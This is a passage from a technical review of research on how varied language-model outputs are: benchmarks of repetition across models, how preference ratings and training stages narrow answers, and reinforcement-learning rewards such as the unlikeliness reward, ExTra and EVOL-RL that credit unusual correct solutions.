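|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 3.25 | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
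| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was barely above 2.24, the score a model would get for giving one perfect answer ten times. Larger models mostly gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family, but the largest Llama was more varied than the 70B version, and GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. The smallest Llama gave the most varied answers, but their quality was so low that its utility was below GPT-4o's.

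GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all now old models, roughly matched the variety of the eight people when Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. The models could produce other answers, but rarely did so when each request started afresh. A general instruction to be original helped only slightly.

### Different models, similar answers

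*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much more variety a user would get by switching to another company's model. Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains 26,070 open-ended requests extracted from WildChat. More than 70 models answered the same 100 of these requests, 50 times each, and an embedding model measured how similar the replies were, with 1 as the maximum.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies to unrelated requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues also pooled replies from 25 models and took the 50 most similar replies to each request. On average, those 50 came from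 about eight models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that replies to unrelated requests are a poor comparison. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" express different ideas, but an embedding model will rate them as similar because both are short English metaphors about time. From the original replies, they compared pairs that answered the same request with different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The repetition is therefore real, but much smaller than a comparison of 0.8 with 0.1 suggests.

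They also checked the study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the replies seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. In replies from 43 of the other models that the original study had tested, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. In their own test of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the replies used a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

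Across all twelve topics, the newer models' replies had an average within-model similarity of 0.805, so this kind of repetition hasn't disappeared. We can't tell from either study whether people would give more varied replies, and the river is a very old human metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three requests, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

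Studies that compare models with people do find that models' output varies less. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compares teaching materials from models and people, such as mathematics problems and feedback on essays. Even when prompts asked for variety, the materials from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were 66.2% more alike than human ones on a measure of shared phrases and 27.3% more alike on an embedding measure. The prompts enlarged the vocabulary but hardly changed the types of teaching material.

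### New experiments on the same few ideas

Repetition can also limit a model that does research. In *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six recent models try to improve a program that trains a small language model. Each model proposed 100 changes, one after another. The system tested each change and kept it only if it improved the program.

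Value was the share of changes that the system kept. Zhao and colleagues measured novelty separately, at two levels. A proposal was new at the fine level if the model hadn't already set the same variables to the same values, and new at the broad level if it hadn't already changed that combination of variables at all. Changing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 and later to 0.03 would count as two new proposals at the fine level but only one at the broad level.

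| Model | Value | Fine novelty | Broad novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

GPT-5.5 had the highest value and the lowest broad novelty. It often kept adjusting the same variables, once for 13 proposals in a row. A score that counted only successful changes would rank it first, but models with more broad novelty tended to improve the program more (correlation 0.79). Proposals that were new at the broad level made up 37% of the total but produced 62.8% of the improvement.

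With only six models, that correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.063). The second result could simply reflect timing. Most models concentrated on familiar variables in later rounds, so many of the broadly new proposals came early, when the program was probably easiest to improve. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether making a model explore more widely would improve its results.

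A third measure counted an idea as departing from existing knowledge unless the model's reasoning explicitly based it on a particular source. The four models whose reasoning was available scored between 0.85 and 0.94. These scores are weak evidence of originality, because a model can use a well-known idea without naming its source.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Developers usually train a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning on example conversations teaches it to answer requests. Then, in preference training, people compare or rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If those people prefer familiar answers, the model will learn to give them.

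Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a public set of rated answers. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal ratings for correctness, and calculated how probable a base model found each answer. Raters tended to give the more probable answer a higher rating for overall helpfulness. The paper treats a rating as

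rating = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model) + noise,

and estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An α of zero would mean no preference for typical text.

The paper then derives what such ratings would do to a model. Preference training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the model's earlier probabilities. The ideal result of that training is

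new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × e^(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose three metaphors for time are equally good, and the base model would write "river" 50% of the time, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 20%. If α is twice β, then γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78% for "river", 17% for "thief" and 5% for "weaver". A mild preference for the familiar has made "river" dominant.

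If raters had no such preference, γ would be 1 and the shares would stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. In this idealised model, scoring all good answers equally keeps whatever variety the base model had. Real training only approximates this result, so it might still lose variety in other ways.

The weak point is the assumption that two equally correct answers are equally good. One may be clearer or better organised, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Raters who reward clarity would then seem to reward typicality, so α may partly measure real quality. The effect on the trained model was also derived rather than tested. Testing it directly would mean training copies of one base model on the same ratings, with and without a correction for typicality, and comparing the variety of their answers.

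*Verbalized Sampling* also proposes prompting the model for several answers and a probability for each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Preference training therefore doesn't erase the rarer answers, but this result doesn't show why they became rare.

### Repetition before anyone rates an answer

Studies comparing base models with finished chat models usually find that the chat models give less varied answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites several of these studies, but also one in which models trained on preferences could do better than base models when quality was scored along with variety. Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can't show which training stage caused the change, so Fortier, Chen and West tested the intermediate versions of two model families,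 OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

Most of the repetition was already there after fine-tuning on example conversations. For most of the Infinity-Chat requests, the average similarity was above 0.7 at that point, and preference training and later reinforcement learning raised it only a little. Ratings seem to have little direct effect in these models.

Fortier and colleagues then tested whether the models' preferred images came from the example conversations. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, and it still developed strong preferences for particular images. They then added one metaphor comparing time to a sandwich. This had no effect, and the model compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. The sandwich metaphor had an effect only when they included five to seven copies. When they instead added one metaphor that used the image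 the model already preferred for a subject, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the subject.

A prompt could make a base model repetitive without any fine-tuning. When the prompt only introduced a metaphor about time, the base models' completions varied. When it began "Sure! Happy to help.", Llama's completions used a river 87% of the time, while OLMo's and Qwen's used a thief 85% and 76% of the time. These experiments covered only five subjects and one kind of task, but they suggest that the favourites come from pretraining and that an assistant's style makes them more common.

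Ratings may still have an indirect influence. Developers often use existing models to write training examples, and those models have usually been through preference training. Recent pretraining text may also contain chatbot conversations, which would expose even a base model to chatbot habits. Fortier and colleagues suspect this happened with Qwen, which needed less prompting to converge, but they didn't examine its pretraining data.

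The loss of diversity isn't inevitable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 versions of Olmo 3 and found that the same training method had different effects on diversity depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models gave more varied answers than the ones they should match, and that fine-tuning could correct either too little or too much variety.

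### Sampling settings and shared data

Most chat services let developers raise the temperature, but this doesn't solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues raised it to 2.0 and used min-p, a sampling method intended to increase variety, and 61.2% of the pairs were still above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p may be the wrong test, because it didn't increase diversity in the human evaluations its inventors published. They changed the prompt instead, and with their best prompts the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that a judge could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

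*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) helps explain why temperature has so little effect. When models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. For some questions, the gap between the options was over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the gap, which still leaves odds of about a thousand to one. The paper traces this fault to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

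Different companies' models could resemble one another because they share synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. Ratings could also explain the resemblance, if raters everywhere like the same things. Jiang and colleagues mention shared and synthetic data as possible causes but leave the question open, since most companies don't disclose what they train on.

### One vote for one answer

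The essayist Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, blames the way developers measure success. Popular rankings such as Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two answers, judge each answer separately, so they don't show whether a model wrote almost the same poem for everyone else. Gwern adds that research on "preference learning" mostly predicts what is popular and treats disagreement between raters as noise.

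A small calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose 60% of readers like rhyming poems, 40% like free verse, and the model has no information about which kind a given reader prefers. If it always rhymes, it pleases 60% of them. If it rhymes 60% of the time, it pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A developer who wants the most votes should therefore make it rhyme every time, even if no voter prefers uniformity. One poem of each kind would please everybody, but voters who judge single poems can't reward that.

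Most academic tests also judge models on a single answer or on the best of several. Zhang and colleagues found this in over 90% of the 67 benchmark papers they examined from two recent conferences.

Gwern's evidence that these incentives have changed models is mostly anecdotal. Suno, a company whose models write songs, had trouble with monotonous lyrics and improved them once it decided they were a problem. That fits the view that uniformity results from neglect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. The evidence so far shows that ratings can reward uniformity and that raters' choices correlate with typicality, but not how much of the repetition in current models ratings caused. The experiments on base models suggest that a good part of it has another source.

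### Does the user lose anything?

The same calculation can also be used to defend the models. A reader who wants one poem is most likely to like it if the model writes the popular kind. *NoveltyBench* acknowledges that someone who asks for the best car may want a consistent recommendation, and that consistency is crucial in medicine and law. Its human comparison pools answers from eight people, any one of whom would probably recommend the same car every time, as GPT-4o did.

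For one person with one question, the typical answer may be the right one. Someone who rolled a die only once couldn't tell that it always landed on 14. Repetition becomes a problem when the same person needs several answers. About 15% of the open-ended requests in Infinity-Chat involve brainstorming, where a repeated idea is useless.

The sameness also appears across many users who don't see each other's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and only someone who read the whole collection would have noticed the similarity.

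## Does training on correctness alone narrow a model's solutions, and what widens them?

In some experiments, models trained on a proof checker's verdicts lost variety, even though the checker doesn't favour familiar proofs. The trained models succeeded more often on a single attempt, but with hundreds of attempts at each problem they solved fewer problems than they had before training. Researchers have since tried several rewards that give a correct solution more credit when it is unusual, with promising but uneven results.

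### How GRPO turns verdicts into a signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the standard method for training language models on verified answers. The model makes a group of attempts, called rollouts, at the same problem, and the verifier gives each rollout i a reward r_i, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The method then calculates the rollout's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

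Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the changes small, a clipping rule stops raising a rollout's probability once it has risen by a set factor, such as 1.2, and a penalty discourages drift from an earlier version of the model.

Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. A brilliant solution gets the same 0.58 as a routine one. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, whether its eight solutions were different or identical.

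These figures are for a verifier that only passes or fails an answer. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoRPO* that GRPO can encourage errors when a judge gives marks instead. If negative marks mean "wrong" and four answers get −2, −2, −2 and −1, the mean is −1.75, so the last answer gets a positive advantage even though it is wrong. They propose comparing each answer with the group mean or the lowest acceptable mark, whichever is higher.

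### Common proofs gain, rare ones don't

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied GRPO on formal proofs in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. The researchers trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which already wrote Lean proofs moderately well, on 9,600 theorems with 32 attempts at each, then tested it on 200 others. With one to 16 attempts per theorem, the trained model did much better than the original. Its lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, and at the largest numbers (the test went up to 512) it proved fewer theorems than the original.

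An invented example shows how both can happen. Before training, a model proves theorem A on 50% of its attempts and theorem B on 1%. After training, it proves A on 90% and B on 0.1%. Its average success on a single attempt rises from 26% to 45%. Given 512 attempts, the original model would almost always prove B at least once, but the trained model would do so only 40% of the time, so average pass@512 falls from nearly 100% to 70%.

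He et al. argue that gains over large numbers of attempts have to come from making rare correct proofs more likely. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of every correct proof by 1.2. If a theorem's single-attempt success rate was 50%, it rises to 60%, but its pass@512 was already practically 100%. If the success rate was 1 in 512, the same update barely changes it but raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%.

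To see which proofs GRPO made more likely, they ranked the rollouts for each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the original model, then checked whether the trained model gave each correct proof a higher probability than the original had. The more probable a correct proof had been under the original model, the more likely it was to gain, and the rarest almost never did. They call this rank bias.

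They don't think GRPO's objective causes the bias towards common proofs. Making a rare proof 20% more probable improves the objective as much as doing the same for a common one, and it takes less probability away from everything else. They therefore suspect the optimiser, the procedure that turns the objective into changes in the model's parameters. The same bias appeared when they trained a tiny network on an artificial task with 128 possible actions. The bias also had less effect when the optimiser took two or three steps on each batch of rollouts instead of one, probably because the common proofs reach the clipping limit in the first step and leave the later steps to work on the rare ones.

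This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't show which feature of the optimiser causes it. Repetition may also contribute. If five of six correct rollouts use the same strategy, that strategy gets five sixths of the reinforcement.

GRPO doesn't always have this effect at large numbers of attempts. DeepSeek trained its own version of the same prover with GRPO, on data it hasn't released. With 128 attempts, that version proved 87.5% of the 200 test theorems, compared with 83.1% for the original. The loss may therefore depend on the training data and settings, or appear only with more attempts.

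### How much reward does variety need?

In theory, a small reward for variety is enough. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, compare two objectives. The first is the probability of a correct answer, which can reach its maximum with a single strategy. The second objective adds a term for variety:

probability of a correct answer + λ × average difference between two random rollouts.

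If two correct strategies differ by 1, always using the same one scores 1, while using each half the time scores 1 + λ/2. Zhou and colleagues prove that if λ is positive but below 1/(2D), where D is the largest possible difference between two rollouts, the highest-scoring model is still always correct but uses every correct strategy at least sometimes. This is because moving a little probability from wrong rollouts to correct ones raises accuracy by that amount and lowers the variety term by at most 2λD times that amount, which is less than the gain in accuracy when λ is below the limit.

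The proof describes the best possible model, which training may never reach. In rank bias, for example, training moves a model in a direction its objective doesn't require.

### Four rewards for unusual correct solutions

The unlikeliness reward, from He and colleagues, gives probable solutions less credit:

r_i = R_i × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank_i)/G).

Here R_i is the verifier's score (1 or 0), G is the number of rollouts, and rank_i is 0 for the rollout to which the current model assigns the highest probability. In a group of eight rollouts, a correct proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable and about 0.97 if it is the least probable. Wrong proofs receive 0. GRPO then normalises these rewards as usual.

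Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, propose uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, which works with strategies instead of probabilities. A larger model from the same family reads all the rollouts for a problem and sorts them into clusters by their overall approach. The method then divides each rollout's advantage by a power of its cluster's size:

new advantage_i = A_i / f_i^α.

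The size f_i is the number of rollouts in the cluster, both correct and incorrect. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary GRPO, and the discount for common strategies is strongest when α is 1.

The third method belongs to Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*. It turns each solution into an embedding and compares it with the other correct solutions in the group and up to six remembered from earlier rounds. The bonus b_i is 1 minus the highest similarity it finds, or 0 if the solution is wrong. The method adds this bonus after normalisation:

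new advantage_i = A_i + γ × b_i, with γ = 1.

If the bonus went in earlier, it would change the group's mean and standard deviation and so distort the signal for correctness.

The fourth is a frozen-reference bonus, from Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*. A copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, which never changes, measures how surprising each correct rollout is. The reward becomes

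r_i = R_i + 0.1 × z_i,

where z_i is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's surprisal exceeds the average for correct rollouts on the same problem, limited to between −2 and 2. The rollouts are about 25,000 tokens long and mostly routine, so an average over the whole text would hardly differ from one rollout to the next. The surprisal is therefore an average over only the 100 most surprising tokens.

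The methods use different reference sets, which affects what happens once a rare solution becomes common. Under the unlikeliness reward, the solution loses its advantage as the current model becomes more likely to produce it. Maniparambil and colleagues consider this a weakness because the target keeps moving, but it could also be a safeguard. In experiments by He and colleagues, the number of different proofs fell early in training and then recovered, perhaps because the reward had begun to penalise whichever proofs were dominant. A frozen copy's probabilities don't change, so it would go on rewarding a formerly rare solution even after the model usually produced it, as long as some rollouts for that problem still used a solution that was more likely under the copy.

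### One group of eight

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Five use the quadratic formula correctly, and one factors the expression correctly. Of the two wrong attempts, one makes a slip using the formula, and the other fails to read the answer off a graph. The table gives each attempt's advantage under the five methods, with α = 0.5 for cluster weighting. The last column is factoring's share of the total positive advantage.

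| Method | Formula, correct (each) | Factoring, correct | Formula, wrong | Graph, wrong | Factoring's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | −1.73 | 17% |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.34 to 0.69 | 0.86 | −1.71 | −1.71 | 25% |
| Cluster weighting | 0.24 | 0.58 | −0.71 | −1.73 | 33% |
| ExTra | 0.63 | 0.88 | −1.73 | −1.73 | 22% |
| Frozen-reference bonus | 0.47 | 1.03 | −1.70 | −1.70 | 30% |

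Three rows rely on invented details. For the unlikeliness reward, the correct uses of the formula are the most probable attempts, followed by the slip, the factoring and the graph. For ExTra, each correct use of the formula has a similarity of 0.95 to its nearest neighbour, and the factoring has 0.70. For the last row, all five correct uses of the formula are equally surprising under the reference copy, and the factoring is more surprising. Different details would change the shares, so the shares can't be used to rank the methods.

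All four methods give factoring more of the encouragement, and none lets a wrong attempt outrank a correct one. The cluster weighting also penalises an unsuccessful experiment more than an unsuccessful routine attempt, which may be unintended. The slip belongs to the formula's cluster of six attempts, so the weighting divides its penalty by √6. The graph attempt is alone in its cluster and receives the full −1.73, almost two and a half times as much. Ordinary GRPO would have penalised the two equally. The difference could discourage the exploration that the method is meant to protect. Weighting only the correct rollouts would avoid the problem.

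The same weighting has another risk when answers receive graded scores instead of a pass or fail. Garg and colleagues showed that a wrong answer can then have a positive advantage. If that answer is also unusual, the weighting leaves its advantage at full strength while shrinking the others.

If all eight attempts are correct, the methods differ more.

| Method | Signal when all eight are correct |
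|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | None |
| Unlikeliness reward | None, because the training skips these groups |
| Cluster weighting | None, because dividing zero leaves zero |
| ExTra | Yes, from the bonus alone |
| Frozen-reference bonus | Yes, because the bonus makes the rewards differ |

A model is most likely to repeat itself on problems it always solves, and the three methods that give no signal on those problems do nothing to change that. But a signal can also be too strong. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, seven using the formula and one factoring, and the frozen-reference rewards are normalised as usual. Only the bonus varies within the group, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. Factoring gets an advantage of 2.65 and each use of the formula gets −0.38, so training discourages a correct solution. He and colleagues skip these groups for a similar reason, since they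 want the verifier to determine the direction of every update. ExTra avoids the problem by adding its bonus after normalisation, so no correct solution gets a negative advantage.

### What did the rewards achieve?

On the Lean theorems, the best variant with the unlikeliness reward solved more training problems than ordinary GRPO, but most of the gain came from other changes.

| Training | Problems solved, of 9,600 |
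|---|---|
| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two optimiser steps and a stronger drift penalty | 8,008 |
| The same, with the unlikeliness reward | 8,065 |

The model saw each problem only once, so these figures mostly measure its success on problems it hadn't seen before. The best variant solved 205 more than ordinary GRPO. The extra optimiser step and the stronger penalty account for 148 of these, and the reward for 57. The reward is still useful because it takes almost no computing time. A second optimiser step adds about 70 seconds to each round of training, which otherwise takes roughly 190 seconds. With the reward and only one step, the model still solved 8,023 problems. On the test theorems, the reward clearly improved success when the model had many attempts and slightly reduced it when the model had one or two.

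Hu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and measured AUC@K, roughly the average of pass@k over every k from 1 to K. They tested mathematics on the AIME, an American competition, and on part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions.

| Test | K | Before RL | Ordinary RL | Uniqueness-aware RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 64 | 0.131 | 0.116 | 0.160 |
| AIME | 256 | 0.302 | 0.273 | 0.335 |
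| HLE mathematics | 64 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.138 |
| HLE mathematics | 256 | 0.291 | 0.273 | 0.291 |
| Physics | 64 | 0.212 | 0.228 | 0.236 |
| Physics | 256 | 0.322 | 0.304 | 0.347 |
| Medicine | 64 | 0.555 | 0.560 | 0.564 |
| Medicine | 256 | 0.682 | 0.686 | 0.690 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score on AIME at both values of K. In physics it raised the score at K = 64 and lowered it at K = 256, the same pattern He and colleagues found in Lean. In medicine it did not lower the score. Narrowing therefore depends on the task and the number of attempts. The uniqueness-aware version beat ordinary training in every row, though by very little in medicine. On the HLE questions at K = 256, it only matched the model before training. With another model, Qwen3-8B, it also beat two rival methods for keeping a model's output varied, by 0.004 to 0.016 at K = 64.

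ExTra combines its novelty bonus with a second technique for problems where every attempt fails. It keeps the most promising beginning of a failed attempt, meaning the one during which the model was least uncertain about its next words, and lets the model continue from there. The table gives averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
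| Restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Novelty bonus only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Both | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The novelty bonus produced most of the improvement and also raised accuracy on single attempts. Restarts without the bonus slightly reduced pass@16, perhaps because the model kept returning to similar beginnings. With a second small model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method gained only 1.0 point on pass@1 and 2.6 on pass@16.

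Too large a bonus lowers accuracy, even though only correct solutions can earn it. With the restarts in place, raising the bonus size γ from 1 to 5 cut pass@1 from 52.0% to 41.6% and pass@16 from 73.2% to 60.9%, leaving both below ordinary GRPO. A very large bonus probably outweighs the difference between right and wrong answers in the updates.

*ExTra* also compared ways of measuring novelty. Embeddings reached 73.2% on pass@16, compared with 68.2% for new four-word sequences and 67.9% for surprisal under the current model. Lee and colleagues found that embeddings can place two versions of one strategy farther apart than two different strategies, but a noisy measure of strategy can apparently still help as a training reward. The embedding measure is also slow, adding about 200 seconds to each training step.

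### Trained on puzzles, tested on mathematics

Maniparambil and colleagues designed the frozen-reference experiment to test whether training on logic puzzles improves a model's mathematics. They first fine-tuned OLMo3-7B on worked solutions to four kinds of puzzle, then applied reinforcement learning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that works better with very long rollouts. They used no mathematics problems at either stage. They tested the model's mathematics on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems.

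| Training | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5% | 16.0% |
| Fine-tuned on puzzles | 2.7% | 23.0% |
| Then ordinary RL | 2.8% | 29.0% |
| Or RL with the novelty bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised pass@32 here, so the model didn't become narrower in the sense that matters to He and colleagues, but its reasoning did. In a count based on a classifier's labels for each passage of reasoning, tentative guesses fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per attempt and abandoned approaches from 0.41 to 0.08, while calculating and checking increased. With the bonus, guesses rose back to 1.2 and abandoned approaches to 0.41. A model can therefore explore less and still solve more problems, at least for a while.

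Maniparambil and colleagues believe that the bonus helped because it kept the model able to change course. The evidence for this is weak. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinarily trained model didn't, but only three of its 24 successful attempts on those problems contained the pattern the researchers looked for, a guess followed closely by a retreat or the reverse. The ordinarily trained model solved nine problems that the other didn't. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would happen by chance about 23% of the time.

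The bonus also made the model much worse at one of the training puzzles. In Bridges, where the player connects islands, its single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) was 79.5% after ordinary training but only 46.0% with the bonus. Accuracy fell from 57% to 47% on another puzzle and rose on the other two, by 13.2 and 2.5 points. On easier mathematics tests, the bonus lowered pass@1 slightly, by about a point or less.

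The effect on pass@1 varies. The unlikeliness reward lowered it slightly, while ExTra raised it by several points. *Rewarding the Rare* reports no loss. The frozen-reference bonus hardly changed pass@1 on mathematics but lowered it sharply on Bridges. When users see only one answer, it makes sense to test for a drop in pass@1 before adopting such a reward.

### When a majority vote stands in for the truth

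A model can train on problems that have no answer key by using its own majority vote. It attempts each problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that agree with it. TTRL is a well-known method of this kind. When Zhou and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the range of problems the model could solve narrowed. The model's pass@1 on those problems rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but its pass@16 fell from 32.4% to 16.7%, which means that 15 further attempts at each problem no longer solved anything that the first attempt hadn't.

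Without a verifier, novelty is much harder to reward safely, because a rare answer is usually a wrong one. The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, called EVOL-RL, therefore lets the vote decide first and uses novelty only to rank attempts on the same side of it:

- in the majority: 0.5 + 0.5u, which lies between 0.5 and 1;
- in the minority: −1 + 0.5u, which lies between −1 and −0.5;
- with no usable final answer: −1.

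Here u runs from 0 for the least original attempt on that side to 1 for the most original. It uses embeddings to compare the attempts' reasoning, not just their final answers.

In the group of eight, six attempts give the same answers, 2 and 3. If the factoring is the most original of these six, it gets 1.0, and the most typical use of the formula gets 0.5. Of the two wrong attempts, the failed graph would probably count as more original, so it gets −0.5 and the slip gets −1. Cluster weighting does the opposite, penalising the unusual error more.

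The gap between the two ranges means that majority answers always score higher than minority answers, even when the majority is wrong. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, the most original route to that answer gets the full reward of 1.0, while a correct attempt gets at most −0.5. The method relies on the model continuing to produce correct minority answers until they can win a later vote. To see whether this happened in training on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, Zhou and colleagues looked at the problems where the majority was wrong and measured the share with at least one correct minority attempt. Between steps 40 and 105 of training, that share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with TTRL but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

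The improvement carried over to new problems. After training on AIME 2024 without an answer key, Qwen3-4B scored as follows on AIME 2025.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

The novelty reward accounts for only part of EVOL-RL's gains. The method also rewards less predictable word choices and relaxes the clipping rule so that rare successes can gain more probability. After training on MATH-500, removing the novelty ranking cut pass@16 on AIME 2024 from 43.2% to 27.0%, the largest drop from any single change. After training on AIME 2024, removing it cut pass@16 from 40.9% to 35.6%, and removing either of the other two parts caused a larger drop.

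Zhou and colleagues also added all three parts to ordinary GRPO with a true answer key. On AIME 2024, pass@1 rose by 8.5 points and pass@16 by 12.7. Like ExTra's results, these gains suggest that variety and single-attempt accuracy can improve together, though the three parts were again combined, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Do more solved problems mean more ideas?

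A model can raise its pass@k without finding new approaches. If its chance of solving a problem on one attempt rises from 10% to 15%, its pass@16 rises from 81% to 93%, even if it uses the same strategy every time. This could explain the gains from ExTra and EVOL-RL, which raised both pass@1 and pass@k. It is less likely to explain the frozen-reference bonus's gain on OlymMATH-Hard, where pass@32 rose by seven points and pass@1 by only 0.4.

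Luck is another explanation when a test checks only the final answer. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses per problem would include the right answer on about 23% of problems. Random guessing would give an AUC@64 of about 0.03, as large as the gain from 0.131 to 0.160 in *Rewarding the Rare*. This doesn't show that the model was guessing, but a method that only scattered its wrong answers more widely could produce some of the same improvement. Luck doesn't explain the Lean results, because a lucky guess at the answer won't pass a proof checker.

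Counting strategies directly is more convincing. Hu and colleagues collected human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems, merged those that shared an approach, and checked how many of these approaches appeared among a model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. On one geometry problem, the model before training found two of the five human approaches, and the uniqueness-aware model found all five. On a counting problem, the number rose from one of four to three. But the two models tied on 16 of the 20 problems. The uniqueness-aware model won the other four, which could be chance, since one of two equally good models would win all four about one time in eight. The comparison also leaves out a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the weighting made the difference.

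EVOL-RL has similar evidence. Zhou and colleagues had a large language model compare pairs of correct solutions to the same AIME problem. It classed 11.1% of the pairs as using different approaches before training and 22.2% afterwards. There were only 25 pairs before and 51 after, and again there was no comparison with a model trained on correctness alone.

These experiments all used small models, with about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mostly tested them on mathematics. He and colleagues also worked with short proofs of at most 512 tokens, and they warn that models that reason at length may behave differently. A larger model may know more correct strategies to begin with, so it could have more variety to lose or need less help keeping it.

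These experiments also measure only a modest kind of novelty. Every method compares a solution with the model's own other attempts or with what an earlier version of the model would probably have produced. The count of strategies credited a model only for approaches that people had already written down. The rewards may help a model use more of the mathematics it has already learned, but these tests can't show whether it has found anything that mathematicians don't know.

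## How can surprise be rewarded when truth is uncertain?

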